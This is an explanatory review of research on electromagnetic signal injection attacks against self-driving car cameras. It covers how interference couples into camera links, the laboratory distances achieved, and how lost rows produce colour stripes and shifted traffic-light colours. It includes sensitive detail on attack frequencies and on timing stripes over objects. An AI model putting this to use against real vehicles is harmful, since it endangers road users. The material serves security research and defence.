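# Electromagnetic signal injection attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles

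## How a driving camera turns light into decisions

An electromagnetic signal injection attack (ESIA) directs radio energy at a device so that its wiring picks up a false signal. If the target is a self-driving car's camera, the false signal mixes with the image data between the sensor and the computer, so the picture is already wrong when the first piece of software receives it. The car may then miss a vehicle, react to one that is not there or misread the colour of a traffic light. Whether it makes these errors depends on how the camera and the driving software normally work.

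Most autonomous cars combine cameras with other sensors. The sixth-generation system of the robotaxi operator Waymo has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and the company's newest imager has a resolution of 17 megapixels (Waymo, 2026). Some designs rely on cameras alone, an approach that Waymo's chief executive rejects in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Laboratory research on ESIA has often used a 5-megapixel camera module on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. This setup has the same kinds of processing stages as a car's camera system, but different cables, housings and chips.

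### From light to a colour picture

A lens focuses the scene onto an image sensor, a grid of millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it and registers only shades of grey, according to *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020). To capture colour, manufacturers lay a mosaic of tiny filters over the grid. The most common is the Bayer filter, a repeating two-by-two block of one red, two green and one blue filter. Green appears twice because human eyes are more sensitive to it. The front camera of the Kia test car in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) delivers its frames in Bayer format.

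In the mosaic, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) bases its explanation of camera glitches on this pattern. The raw data contain one number per pixel and no colour labels. The processor assigns each number a colour by its row and column alone, so a missing row can give the rows beneath it the wrong colours.

Carmakers also use filter patterns other than Bayer. *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), lists patterns that replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones. Colour errors seen on a Bayer sensor may therefore look different on those cameras. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues found no attack or defence study that took the filter pattern into account.

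Next the sensor measures the charge. An analogue-to-digital converter turns each pixel's voltage into a whole number, usually between 0 for black and 255 for full brightness; a higher-resolution converter has more levels. Nearly all consumer and vehicle cameras use CMOS sensors. In these, the rows commonly start their exposure one after another, and the sensor reads out one row while the next is still gathering light. Column-level amplifiers boost the voltages just before conversion, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017).

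A CCD sensor, the older type, exposes every pixel at once and then shifts the charges from cell to cell until they reach a single measuring unit. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, argue that this long path gives interference more places to enter, and that the amplifier at the end strengthens it. Results from CCD cameras are thus a poor guide to cars, which now use CMOS sensors almost exclusively.

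Many sensors also contain optically black pixels, which are ordinary photodiodes under a cover that keeps out all light. Ideally they would read zero, but heat and other noise give them a small value, which the processor uses to correct the black level of the whole picture. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these pixels to detect interference.

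The sensor sends its numbers to the processor one row per packet, with short packets marking the start and end of each frame. The usual interface standard, MIPI CSI-2, carries the data over up to four pairs of wires. The two wires of a pair carry opposite voltages and the receiver takes the difference between them, so a disturbance cancels out only if it is equal on both. For longer distances, Kühr and colleagues write, manufacturers often convert the stream to proprietary formats and send it over coaxial cable. An attacker would then face a different target from the short cable on a hobby board.

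At the other end, an image signal processor (ISP) builds the picture. Its main task is demosaicing, which means reconstructing all three colours at every pixel. A pixel under a red filter supplies its own red value and is surrounded by four green pixels. If they read 98, 102, 97 and 103, the simplest method averages them and sets the missing green value to 100. The four blue pixels at its corners supply the blue value in the same way. This method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar and every row being in the right place. The ISP then corrects the colour balance, reduces noise and may compress the result. Later software often uses the finished picture to set the exposure of later frames, so a corrupted frame can in principle affect the ones that follow.

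### From picture to steering

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides the driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception uses neural networks to locate vehicles, pedestrians and road markings in the sensor data. Planning works out a path from that description, and control converts the path into commands to the wheels. The planner doesn't receive the camera images, so if perception misses a motorcycle, the planner computes a path as if the motorcycle weren't there. Some newer systems merge the stages into one network that goes from images to a trajectory, and many combine the camera with lidar or radar before they plan.

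Two perception tasks recur in the research on ESIA. Object detection draws a box around each object and names its class. Drivable area segmentation marks the pixels that show road the car may drive on. A segmentation error can be as serious as a detection error, because if an oncoming lane is wrongly marked as drivable, a planner may treat it as free space.

Researchers score a detector by how much its boxes overlap the true ones. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. If the detector's box is 40 pixels off, the boxes share 6,000 pixels out of 14,000 and the IoU falls to 0.43. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the box that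 is 20 pixels off counts as correct, while the one that is 40 pixels off counts as a false detection and the car counts as missed.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If ten cars are in view and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and the system ignores boxes below a cut-off that engineers choose. A lower cut-off finds more objects but usually lets through more false boxes. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all cut-offs. mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1, is the mean of that area over all object classes at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

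All three recognition errors that Jiang and colleagues distinguish affect mAP50. Hiding an object lowers recall, creating a false one lowers precision, and making the detector mistake one object for another lowers both. But mAP50 gives a distant parked van the same weight as a van directly ahead, and Liao and colleagues caution that not every wrong prediction leads to a driving risk.

For segmentation the usual score is mIoU, the same overlap ratio computed on regions and averaged over classes. For example, an image might have one million pixels, of which 200,000 are drivable. If a model marks 180,000 pixels as drivable, 170,000 of them correctly, the IoU for road is 170,000 / 210,000, or 0.81. For everything else it is 790,000 / 830,000, or 0.95, and the mean of the two is 0.88. A large, easy background can keep the average high even when the model segments the road poorly, so a drop in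 mIoU is not directly comparable to an equal drop in mAP50.

### Why a wire can act as an antenna

A changing electromagnetic field pushes the electrons in any conductor back and forth. In a radio receiver, a passing wave induces a small voltage in the aerial, and a circuit amplifies it. A wave also induces a voltage in a camera cable or a copper track on a circuit board, although neither is designed to act as an aerial. The size of that voltage depends on factors including the wave's frequency and the circuit's layout.

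*Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) explains why interference affects analogue sensors more than digital chips. Weak interference typically causes fluctuations of a few thousandths of a volt. These are too small to disrupt a chip that runs on two volts, but the raw signal from an analogue sensor may be no larger. Once the signal and the interference have merged, nothing in the circuit separates the voltage produced by light or sound from that produced by a transmitter, and devices generally accept sensor readings without any check.

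Most electromagnetic interference is accidental. Lightning, electric trains and transformers all produce it, and engineers have long had rules and tests, under the name of electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), to keep devices working in its presence. Intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI), the wider class that includes ESIA, follows the same physics, but a person chooses the signal. An attacker can buy a copy of the target, find its weak points and concentrate a modest amount of power there, whereas a passing train's interference isn't aimed at any particular circuit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that complying with EMC standards is not enough, because earlier experiments disturbed devices that had the usual shielding, filtering and grounding. Most of those experiments put the transmitter close to the device, so they show that the standards leave a gap but are weaker evidence of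 its size on a road.

Other ways of deceiving a camera work through the scene or the optics. A sticker on a stop sign can make a recognition model misclassify the sign, a laser can dazzle the sensor or tint a traffic light, and ultrasound can blur the picture by shaking the parts that stabilise it. The sticker requires access to the object and stays there for anyone to find, while the laser needs a clear line to its target. An ESIA leaves the scene untouched and needs no line of sight, because radio waves pass through many materials. ESIAs had received little attention by comparison. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers in 2024, and their one example of electromagnetic interference was an attack on CCD sensors. They rated its potential impact as severe but its overall risk as medium, because it required some knowledge of the system and possibly a short range.

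### How the research developed

Research on electromagnetic attacks began in the 1960s with the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse as a way to disable aircraft and communications, according to *SoK*, a survey of over 80 publications on intentional electromagnetic interference (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026). By the late 1990s, attention had moved to kilowatt transmitters that could disrupt or destroy civilian electronics. Over the past two decades, computer security researchers have turned to small, low-power equipment to try to control what a device does.

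The survey credits Foo Kune and colleagues with the first systematic attacks of this low-power kind. In 2013 they used less than 10 watts to feed false signals into implanted cardiac devices and microphones. The signals imitated real measurements, such as a heartbeat or a human voice, so the software received them as data.

In a paper posted in 2021, Köhler and colleagues applied electromagnetic signal injection to cameras. They could change the brightness of individual pixels on CCD sensors, though an attacker cannot align a pattern with the readout without seeing the camera's output. They also tried the attack on two CMOS sensors to support their hypothesis that the CCD's architecture caused its weakness.

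By 2023, owners of phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi cameras had been posting pictures crossed by purple stripes for almost a decade, and some suspected interference. That year, Jiang and colleagues deliberately reproduced the stripes in eight commercial camera systems and traced them to the link between sensor and processor. Their work extended the attack to CMOS sensors, the kind that cars use.

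Liao and colleagues then studied driving scenes. Collecting real attack images is expensive because it requires professional equipment and cameras that save raw data, so they wrote a program that imitates the stripes and applied it to pictures from BDD100K, a public set of labelled driving images. Their comparisons across weather, road type and time of day are therefore based on simulated attacks.

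*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) reported translucent coloured bands in images from a CMOS sensor, without any lost rows. Researchers had previously considered CMOS pixels hard to manipulate directly. Two papers from 2026 widened the range of targets. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* uses simulated interference, with stripes that an optimiser can adjust, against software that follows objects from frame to frame. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* describes a physical attack on a modern camera at a single, unoptimised frequency.

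In a 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues found far more demonstrations of attacks than analyses of defences. They also found that most of the demonstrated attacks still require the attacker to have physical access to the target or be close to it.

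## How radio energy gets into camera wiring, and from how far

A transmitter near a camera adds a voltage to the one that the camera's wiring already carries. Jiang, Long and colleagues describe this in their 2026 survey with one equation:

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

Here V(t) is the voltage that arrives at the receiving circuit at time t, V_true(t) is the genuine signal, and V_adv(t) is the attacker's signal as it leaves the antenna. The transfer function T represents everything that happens to the attacker's signal on its way into the wire. Engineers call this transfer of energy "coupling".

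If an attacker's signal has an amplitude of 20 volts and a two-hundredth of it gets into a wire, the wire carries an extra 0.1 volts. In an 8-bit analogue-to-digital converter with a range of 1 volt, this shifts the reading by about 25 of its 255 steps. A digital receiver reads each voltage as either 0 or 1, so the extra 0.1 volts has no effect unless it pushes the total across the threshold. Interference with an analogue signal therefore grows gradually, while interference with a digital signal tends to appear abruptly. The *GlitchHiker* experiments fit this pattern, as Jiang, Ji and colleagues corrupted more than 95% of the captured images once the signal was strong enough to disturb the camera link at a given distance.

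### What the transfer function depends on

According to Jiang, Long and colleagues, how much of the signal reaches a camera's wiring depends on the distance and angle between attacker and target, the materials of the casing and circuit board, and the location of the wire that picks up the signal. A well-grounded metal enclosure generally lets less through than an ungrounded plastic one. Frequency also matters, because a wire responds most strongly near its resonant frequency, which depends on its length and the circuit around it. The wires inside electronic devices range from a few millimetres to several metres long, so the relevant frequencies run from megahertz to gigahertz.

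Zhang, Yang and colleagues varied several of these factors one at a time on a Raspberry Pi camera. They gauged the interference by the spread of values from pixels they had covered to block light, a measurement their detection method also uses. Coloured stripes appeared at every frequency they tried between 25 and 100 MHz, but the strength of the disturbance rose and fell across that range. It also changed with the antenna's angle to the cable, and was strong at 0 and 90 degrees and weakest at 60.

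They tested cables from 16 to 100 centimetres, and the longest picked up the least, while those of 30 and 75 centimetres picked up more, even though a longer wire might be expected to make a better antenna. A car's camera cable may be several metres long, and these results don't show whether that makes it more or less exposed than the short ribbon on a hobby board. Small differences in the data may also be unreliable, because the disturbance dropped abruptly at 3.5 watts before rising again at 5, which the researchers attributed to an unstable amplifier.

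### Disrupting and controlling attacks

Jiang, Long and colleagues distinguish disrupting attacks, which are meant only to make the camera's data wrong, from controlling attacks, which are meant to produce a particular error. Disrupting attacks are easier because they need no timing. A continuous sine wave is enough, and the attacker needs only a rough idea of which frequencies the target is sensitive to.

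For a controlling attack, the interference must arrive while the circuit is reading the part of the signal that the attacker wants to change. Sometimes only the order of events matters, as with false speech, which can enter a microphone at any moment if its sounds are in the right order. Attacking a camera needs more precise timing because the camera sends the rows of each picture in sequence. To put a stripe across a particular car in the image, the attacker has to transmit at the right point in the frame.

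Jiang, Ji and colleagues used a second probe to pick up faint radio emissions from the camera's data link, then timed their attack signal to match. This let them choose the position, width and number of the stripes, which had previously appeared at random. But such emissions are weak, and Jiang, Long and colleagues point out that an attacker often has to be close to the camera to detect them. A more powerful transmitter doesn't make them easier to detect, so the range of an attack that controls the stripes may depend on how far away the attacker can pick up the emissions.

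Some controlling attacks need a precise signal strength, for example to make a thermometer show 80 degrees when it should show 70. In nearly all the published cases, the researchers could watch the target's output while they adjusted their signal, which a real attacker usually can't do. Small changes in distance or angle alter the transfer function, so such attacks often work only on stationary targets, which seriously limits their use against a moving car. Adding stripes to an image requires less precision, because the signal only has to be strong enough to corrupt a row.

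### Why paired wires do not cancel all the interference

The paired wires of a MIPI CSI-2 camera link use differential signalling, which protects against interference because the receiver reads the difference between the two wires' voltages. If the wires carry +0.1 and −0.1 volts, the difference is 0.2 volts, which the receiver reads as a 1. If interference adds 0.5 volts to both, they carry 0.6 and 0.4 volts, and the difference is still 0.2. The two wires should pick up nearly the same interference because they run side by side and have the same length.

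A differential pair loses its protection if its two wires pick up different amounts of interference. Suppose the interference raises the positive wire from 0.1 to 0.3 volts and the negative one from −0.1 to 0.4 volts. The difference between them changes from 0.2 to −0.1 volts, so the receiver reads a 0 instead of a 1.

Even equal interference can leave a trace, as Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling*, explain. They model the output of the subtracting circuit as

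o = G_dm · v_dm + G_cm · v_cm + F(v_dm, v_cm) + n

where v_dm is the difference between the wires, v_cm is their average, the two G terms show how strongly the circuit amplifies each, F is distortion and n is noise. In a perfect circuit G_cm and F would be zero and the average would drop out. Real circuits typically weaken it by 70 to 120 decibels. At 70 decibels, 1 volt of shared interference leaves about 0.3 millivolts, too little to flip a bit.

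That figure holds only at the frequencies the circuit was designed for. The circuit's two inputs are never exactly alike, so it turns some of the voltage they share into a difference between them, and its transistors add distortion. Both effects grow sharply at higher frequencies. Zhang and Rasmussen used this weakness to change bits on a real system, with success rates of up to 90%, and to inject a message wirelessly into a CAN bus, the network that connects control units in many cars.

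Their explanation may not fully apply to cameras. A camera link carries far more data per second than a CAN bus, so its receiver has to work at much higher frequencies. A signal well outside a CAN receiver's frequency range could fall within a camera receiver's, where the subtraction should still work well. In that case, the interference more likely gets in because the two wires pick it up unequally, as the measurements in *GlitchHiker* suggest.

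Jiang, Ji and colleagues placed a magnetic probe at each of three points on a Raspberry Pi camera system, shielding the other two each time. Glitches appeared only when the probe was over the line between the sensor and the processor. The researchers then connected an oscilloscope to both wires of a data pair. The interference differed in strength between the wires, so some of it remained after one signal was subtracted from the other. This trace alone would be modest evidence, because an oscilloscope's own leads can pick up stray signals. But the computer's log also recorded many transmission errors while the glitches appeared. Its processor discards rows that arrive with such errors, which starts the coloured stripes.

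Together, these observations are good evidence that interference can defeat the differential link on this camera, at least with a strong source right beside the cable. They don't show how unequal the pickup would be from several metres away, or on the coaxial cable that many cars use. Jiang, Long and colleagues rate differential signalling and twisted wires as only moderately robust defences.

### Distances measured on cameras

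All the successful tests on CMOS cameras in the table took place within arm's reach.

| Camera | Transmitting antenna | Greatest distance with a visible effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three development boards with exposed cameras | Magnetic probe | 7.8 to 8.2 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
| Two dashboard cameras | Magnetic probe | 4.0 and 7.5 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
| Home security camera | Magnetic probe | 3.2 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
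| Smartphone | Magnetic probe | 1.8 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
| Door-access camera | Magnetic probe | 1.5 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
| Exposed camera module | Directional antenna | Over 30 cm | Jiang, Ji and colleagues |
| Exposed camera module | Omnidirectional, 3 W | Under 20 cm | Zhang, Yang and colleagues |
| Exposed camera module | Omnidirectional, 3 W | 5 cm, the only distance reported | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |

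*GlitchHiker* reports attacks on eight camera systems, but only one, an exposed module targeted with a directional antenna, was attacked from 30 cm. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it describes attacks on the eight systems "in their original packages at a distance of up to 30 cm". With the magnetic probe, the attack worked on the five sealed products only at distances between 1.5 and 7.5 cm. It worked on all three exposed boards at about 8 cm, which suggests that housings help, although the products also differ in their circuits.

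Power is harder to compare across these experiments. Jiang, Ji and colleagues report levels from about 0.03 to 3 milliwatts in their distance test. These appear to be the signal generator's settings, and its output then passed through an amplifier, so the antenna would have transmitted much more.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues transmitted at 3 watts by default, with the antenna 5, 10, 15 or 20 centimetres from the sensor. At 5 centimetres, the stripes in the image were barely noticeable below 2 watts. At 20 centimetres and 3 watts, they saw no stripes, and the covered pixels gave the same readings as with the transmitter off. Local emission rules and the limits of their amplifier kept them from trying higher powers at longer range.

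### What these tests imply for longer distances

An attacker beside a road would need a range of metres rather than centimetres. Zhang, Yang and colleagues invoke the inverse-square law, which is the simplest way to estimate the power required. Under this law, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, so the attacker must transmit four times as much to compensate.

If 3 watts is just enough at 15 centimetres, the longest tested distance at which the stripes still appeared, the power needed at 10 metres can be estimated from the ratio of the distances. Ten metres is about 67 times as far. Squaring that ratio gives a factor of about 4,400, so the attacker would need about 13 kilowatts, far more than the small, low-power equipment in the laboratory tests could supply.

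But the inverse-square law applies to the far field, where waves have separated from the antenna and spread out through space. It does not hold in the near field, which extends about a sixth of a wavelength from the antenna. That is about 1.9 metres at 25 MHz, where the wavelength is 12 metres, and 0.5 metres at 100 MHz, where it is 3 metres. All four test distances are well within the near field.

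For an idealised antenna much smaller than the wavelength, the strongest part of the near field weakens with the cube of the distance, so the power needed to produce the same field strength rises with the sixth power of the distance. At 100 MHz, moving from 15 centimetres to the edge of the near field would then require about 1,000 times the power, compared with 10 times under the inverse-square law. Over the full 10 metres, the power would have to increase by a factor of roughly 460,000, from 3 watts to more than a megawatt.

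The attack could also need less than 13 kilowatts. An antenna about as large as its distance from the cable doesn't behave like a point, and its field can weaken more slowly than either rule predicts. This effect may be present in the measurements. At 5 centimetres, stripes were barely noticeable below 2 watts. By the inverse-square law, 3 watts at 15 centimetres should have the same effect as only a third of a watt at 5 centimetres. If the stripes were still clear at 15 centimetres, the coupling fell off more slowly than the law allows. An attacker at 10 metres could also use a different antenna. Jiang, Ji and colleagues went from 8 to more than 30 centimetres by changing theirs. The figure of 13 kilowatts illustrates the scale of the problem, but it could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

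### Attacks that have worked from metres away

Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier attack on electric vehicle charging as a precedent for a range of 10 metres. That attack, *Brokenwire* (Köhler, Baker and colleagues, 2022), interrupted the communication between car and charger in the Combined Charging System, a widely used standard for rapid charging. If that communication fails, charging has to stop. The attack worked on all seven vehicles and 18 chargers tested, using less than 1 watt, and in one case from 47 metres away.

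The charging system is a poor guide to cameras. Its cable is unshielded and about 4 metres long, whereas the cable in the main camera experiments was 16 centimetres long. The attack also exploits behaviour that the charging standards require. When Köhler and colleagues transmitted ordinary radio noise from 1 metre away, even 20 watts had no effect on the charging link. The long range therefore came from a signal suited to that system, and there is no evidence that a camera link has an equivalent weakness.

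*Brokenwire* is a warning against predicting the power an attack needs from distance alone. In the laboratory, 10 milliwatts was enough for the attack to work at 10 metres. Two real cars at the same distance required about 600 milliwatts, while another car at a different site stopped charging at 47 metres with just under 700. Köhler and colleagues compared their laboratory results with the Friis equation, the standard formula for power received across free space, and found the worst agreement close to the antenna. They place the start of the far field at about one wavelength. By that measure, a camera 10 metres from a 25 MHz transmitter would not be fully in the far field.

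More power has extended the range of at least one other electromagnetic attack. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes an eavesdropping attack that directs a radio signal at audio devices and recovers speech from the signals that leak back out. Raising the transmitted power from about 63 milliwatts to 10 watts, roughly 160 times as much, increased the distance from 6 to 30 metres. However, an eavesdropper can use a sensitive receiver to recover a faint signal, while someone who wants to corrupt a camera's data has to overcome the genuine voltage inside the cable.

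Jiang, Long and colleagues found that common claims about extending laboratory attacks to long range with stronger amplifiers and more directional antennas "remain largely unverified in existing literature". The longest distances they report are 7 centimetres for attacks through an electric field alone and 15 centimetres for those through a magnetic field alone. A few attacks that used electromagnetic waves exceeded 6 metres, but they targeted a lidar and a smart speaker rather than cameras.

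They also consider it nearly impossible to compare distances between studies, because the equipment and set-ups differ so much. They propose that researchers measure the voltage the attack induces at a fixed point in the target, and report it with the distance and the success rate over repeated trials. Measuring this voltage in cameras at distances from a few centimetres to several metres would show how quickly the coupling weakens with distance, and whether an attack from 10 metres needs watts, kilowatts or more.

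## How lost image rows become coloured stripes

When interference flips bits on a camera link, it directly damages only the row that the sensor is sending at that moment. A few wrong pixels in one row would be hard to notice. The stripes in attacked pictures are far taller than one row and run across the full width because of what the processor does after it finds the error. Jiang, Ji and colleagues worked out this sequence of events on a Raspberry Pi.

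### How the processor loses a row

The sensor sends each row with a checksum, a number calculated from the row's data. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Suppose a row had three pixels, with values of 12, 7 and 30, and the checksum were their sum, 49. If interference flipped one bit and turned the 7 into 71, the receiver would get 113 instead of 49. Real checksums are more complex but work on the same principle. The mismatch shows that the row is damaged but not which pixel is wrong, so the receiver can't repair it.

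The Raspberry Pi's receiver discards the damaged row. It writes the rows one below another into a buffer, an area of memory set aside for the picture, and a pointer marks the place for the next row. The pointer moves down only after a row passes the check, so when a row fails, the next good row goes into the place meant for the missing one. Every row after that also lands one place too high.

The receiver sets an error flag but leaves no gap in the buffer where the row should have been. When the frame ends, the ISP turns the buffer's contents into a colour picture. If the receiver had kept the damaged row, the rows below it would have stayed in place and kept their colours.

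### Why one loss starts a stripe and another ends it

The rows of a Bayer mosaic alternate between blue-green and green-red, and the ISP assigns colours by position alone. The table shows the first six places in the buffer for a section of the mosaic four pixels wide. B, G and R show each pixel's actual filter.

| Place in buffer | Colours the ISP assigns | No loss | Row 2 lost | Rows 2 and 5 lost |
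|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B G B G | Row 1: B G B G | Row 1: B G B G | Row 1: B G B G |
| 2 | G R G R | Row 2: G R G R | Row 3: B G B G (wrong) | Row 3: B G B G (wrong) |
| 3 | B G B G | Row 3: B G B G | Row 4: G R G R (wrong) | Row 4: G R G R (wrong) |
| 4 | G R G R | Row 4: G R G R | Row 5: B G B G (wrong) | Row 6: G R G R |
| 5 | B G B G | Row 5: B G B G | Row 6: G R G R (wrong) | Row 7: B G B G |
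| 6 | G R G R | Row 6: G R G R | Row 7: B G B G (wrong) | Row 8: G R G R |

After the loss of row 2, row 3 moves into a green-red position, so the ISP reads its blue values as green and its green values as red. The next row has green and red values in a blue-green position, and the error continues down the picture. The loss of row 5 moves everything below it up by one more place, which puts blue-green rows back in blue-green positions and corrects the colours from there down. The result is a stripe of wrong colours with normal colours above and below it.

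If the receiver loses rows 2 and 3 together, row 4 moves into place 2. Rows 2 and 4 are both green-red, so the colours stay right and no stripe appears. The picture is missing two rows, and everything below them sits two places too high. Losing any even number of consecutive rows also leaves the colours right, while losing an odd number has the same effect on colour as losing one.

*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula, based on these rules, for where the stripes appear. If a frame loses rows 100, 200, 300 and 400, one stripe covers places 100 to 198 and another covers places 298 to 396. The second stripe begins at 298 rather than 300 because the first two losses moved the picture up by two rows. If the number of separate losses is odd, the last stripe continues to the bottom because no further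 loss ends it.

### Why the picture is still complete

A frame that has lost rows is too short to fill the buffer, but the finished picture still has its normal height. Jiang, Ji and colleagues traced the rows that fill the gap to two sources.

The receiver doesn't clear the buffer before it writes a new frame. If a 480-row frame loses 4 rows, the receiver fills only the first 476 places, and the last 4 still contain the bottom of a previous frame. The finished picture combines rows captured at two different times, an effect that the researchers call "inter-frame content stitching".

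Interference can also destroy the short packets that mark the start and end of a frame. If the end marker is missing, the receiver keeps adding rows from the next frame to the same buffer, so the bottom of the picture can show part of the next frame. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues assume this happens and simulate it by copying the first rows of the image to the bottom.

The join is barely visible when only a few rows are lost, but when many are lost, a large part of the scene can disappear from the middle of the picture while another part appears at the bottom. In examples from *GlitchHiker*, people vanished from some stitched pictures and reappeared in others. Jiang, Ji and colleagues kept their bursts of interference short so they could study the stripes with as little other change to the picture as possible.

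### What happens to red, green and grey

Suppose an evenly coloured red patch has the values (200, 40, 30) for red, green and blue. In each two-by-two block of the mosaic, the pixel under the red filter reads 200, the two under green filters read 40, and the one under the blue filter reads 30.

Inside a stripe, the ISP treats the two green readings as red and blue, so both of those values become 40. It treats the red and blue readings as green. Their average is (200 + 30) / 2 = 115, so the patch becomes roughly (40, 115, 40), a dark green. Simple demosaicing, though, would leave green values of 200 in one row and 30 in the next, so the patch would show a fine pattern of lines up close.

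The same calculation gives these results for other colours:

| Patch | True values | Values inside a stripe | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (200, 40, 30) | (40, 115, 40) | Dark green |
| Green | (40, 180, 60) | (180, 50, 180) | Magenta |
| Blue | (30, 60, 200) | (60, 115, 60) | Dull green |
| Yellow | (220, 190, 40) | (190, 130, 190) | Pale purple |
| Grey | (120, 120, 120) | (120, 120, 120) | Unchanged |

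The red and blue values are always equal, because both now come from the green pixels. Every colour therefore falls on a scale from green through grey to magenta, and a red object and a blue one can look almost the same. Jiang, Ji and colleagues report the same pattern on a standard colour chart, where red became green, green became purple and the six greys did not change. Liao and colleagues later based their simulated attacks on this exchange of channels.

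However, the stripes in the published photographs are mostly purple, and a stripe across a grey road would be invisible if grey never changed. White balance probably explains the purple. Jiang, Ji and colleagues note that a Bayer sensor's green readings are usually higher than its red and blue ones. The ISP compensates by multiplying red and blue by correction factors, and inside a stripe it applies those factors to the wrong readings.

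If the white-balance factors are 2 for red and 1.5 for blue, a grey patch that should end up as (120, 120, 120) starts as raw readings of 60, 120 and 80. The exchange changes these to 120, 70 and 120. White balance then raises red to 240 and blue to 180, turning the patch a strong pink-purple. The greys on the colour chart stay unchanged, as the simple calculation predicts when all three channels start out equal.

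The same factors also change the result for red. The red patch has raw readings of 100, 40 and 20, which become 40, 60 and 40 inside the stripe. White balance changes these to 80, 60 and 60, which is a dark, slightly reddish grey rather than green. Whether red turns green therefore depends on the sensor and its settings, and the factors used here are only illustrative.

### What this could mean for red lights and stop signs

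By the simple calculation, a red traffic light inside a stripe would look green and a green one would look magenta. With white balance included, the red light might lose most of its colour instead. In either case, software could not reliably identify the signal from colour alone. Software that also uses the lamp's position might still recognise a red light, because the lamp would still be at the top of its housing. If the lamp is so bright that it overloads every pixel at its centre, the centre looks white with or without a stripe, and only the glow around it can change colour.

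A stop sign's red face could turn green or dull grey, but its octagonal outline would remain. The white letters would stay white in the simple calculation but could turn pinkish after white balance. This calculation can't show whether a detector would still recognise the sign, because that depends on how much the detector relies on colour.

These are predictions about pixel values rather than measurements of how a car would react. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a picture of a traffic light changing colour, but this too is an illustration that the researchers made artificially. When Jiang, Ji and colleagues compared their simulated stripes with real ones, the colours sometimes differed because the camera was adjusting its sensitivity and exposure time. Those differences affected detectors' results, so even a good simulation may not predict what a detector will output for an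 attacked frame.

### Why timing decides where a stripe appears

A camera sends its rows in order from top to bottom, so each moment in the transmission corresponds to a height in the picture. Interference halfway through the transmission damages a row near the middle of the picture. If a second burst arrives three quarters of the way through, the stripe runs between the two damaged rows and covers the third quarter of the picture. Jiang, Ji and colleagues used this timing to position their stripes.

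The height of a stripe depends on the time between two bursts. A longer burst destroys more consecutive rows, which makes the stitching more visible, but it may leave no stripe at all if the number of lost rows is even. The simulation in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* is less exact on this point, since it links the height of a stripe to the duration of the interference.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues found that stronger interference generally produced more stripes, and that the position of the stripes depended on which rows the interference happened to corrupt. If the interference isn't timed, the stripes could therefore cover a pedestrian in one frame of a video and an empty stretch of road in the next.

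To hold a stripe in place, an attacker needs to know when each frame starts as well as the camera's frame rate. Even a small error in the rate makes the stripe drift. If a camera takes 30.01 frames per second and the attacker assumes 30, the stripe moves by about 1% of the frame every second. After ten seconds it has moved by a tenth of the frame, which could be enough to miss a distant car entirely.

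The attacker must keep the signal synchronised with the frames throughout the attack. Jiang, Long and colleagues add that a faster link requires finer timing, and that a camera link is much faster than the other data connections researchers have attacked. To cover a particular object, the attacker must also know where it appears in the picture, which changes as the car moves.

### How strong the evidence for lost rows is

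The best evidence that damaged rows are lost comes from the Raspberry Pi's software. Jiang, Ji and colleagues read the source code of the driver for its camera receiver and found the register that records transmission errors. The driver's engineers confirmed that the hardware discards damaged rows. This explains why the computer logged transmission errors when the stripes appeared, although the log alone does not show what happened to the rows.

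The researchers also compared the sizes of raw image files. At a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, a normal file had 384,000 bytes, while one recorded during an attack had 380,928. They took the 3,072-byte difference as a sign that several rows were missing.

The file sizes add little to the evidence for lost rows, which comes mainly from the driver and its engineers. A normal file of 384,000 bytes with 480 rows has 800 bytes per row, so the 3,072-byte difference between the files equals 3.84 rows. If the receiver discarded only whole rows, the difference should be a multiple of 800. The smaller file is also exactly 93 blocks of 4,096 bytes, a common unit for writing data to a file, so the computer may have failed to write the last, partly filled block. A shorter file is also hard to reconcile with frame stitching, which leaves the buffer full.

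In a separate test, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues photographed images on a monitor with and without interference and subtracted one picture from the other. Bright bands in the difference showed where the stripes were, and the researchers used them to calculate which rows were missing. They then deleted the same rows from the clean pictures and compared the results with the attacked pictures.

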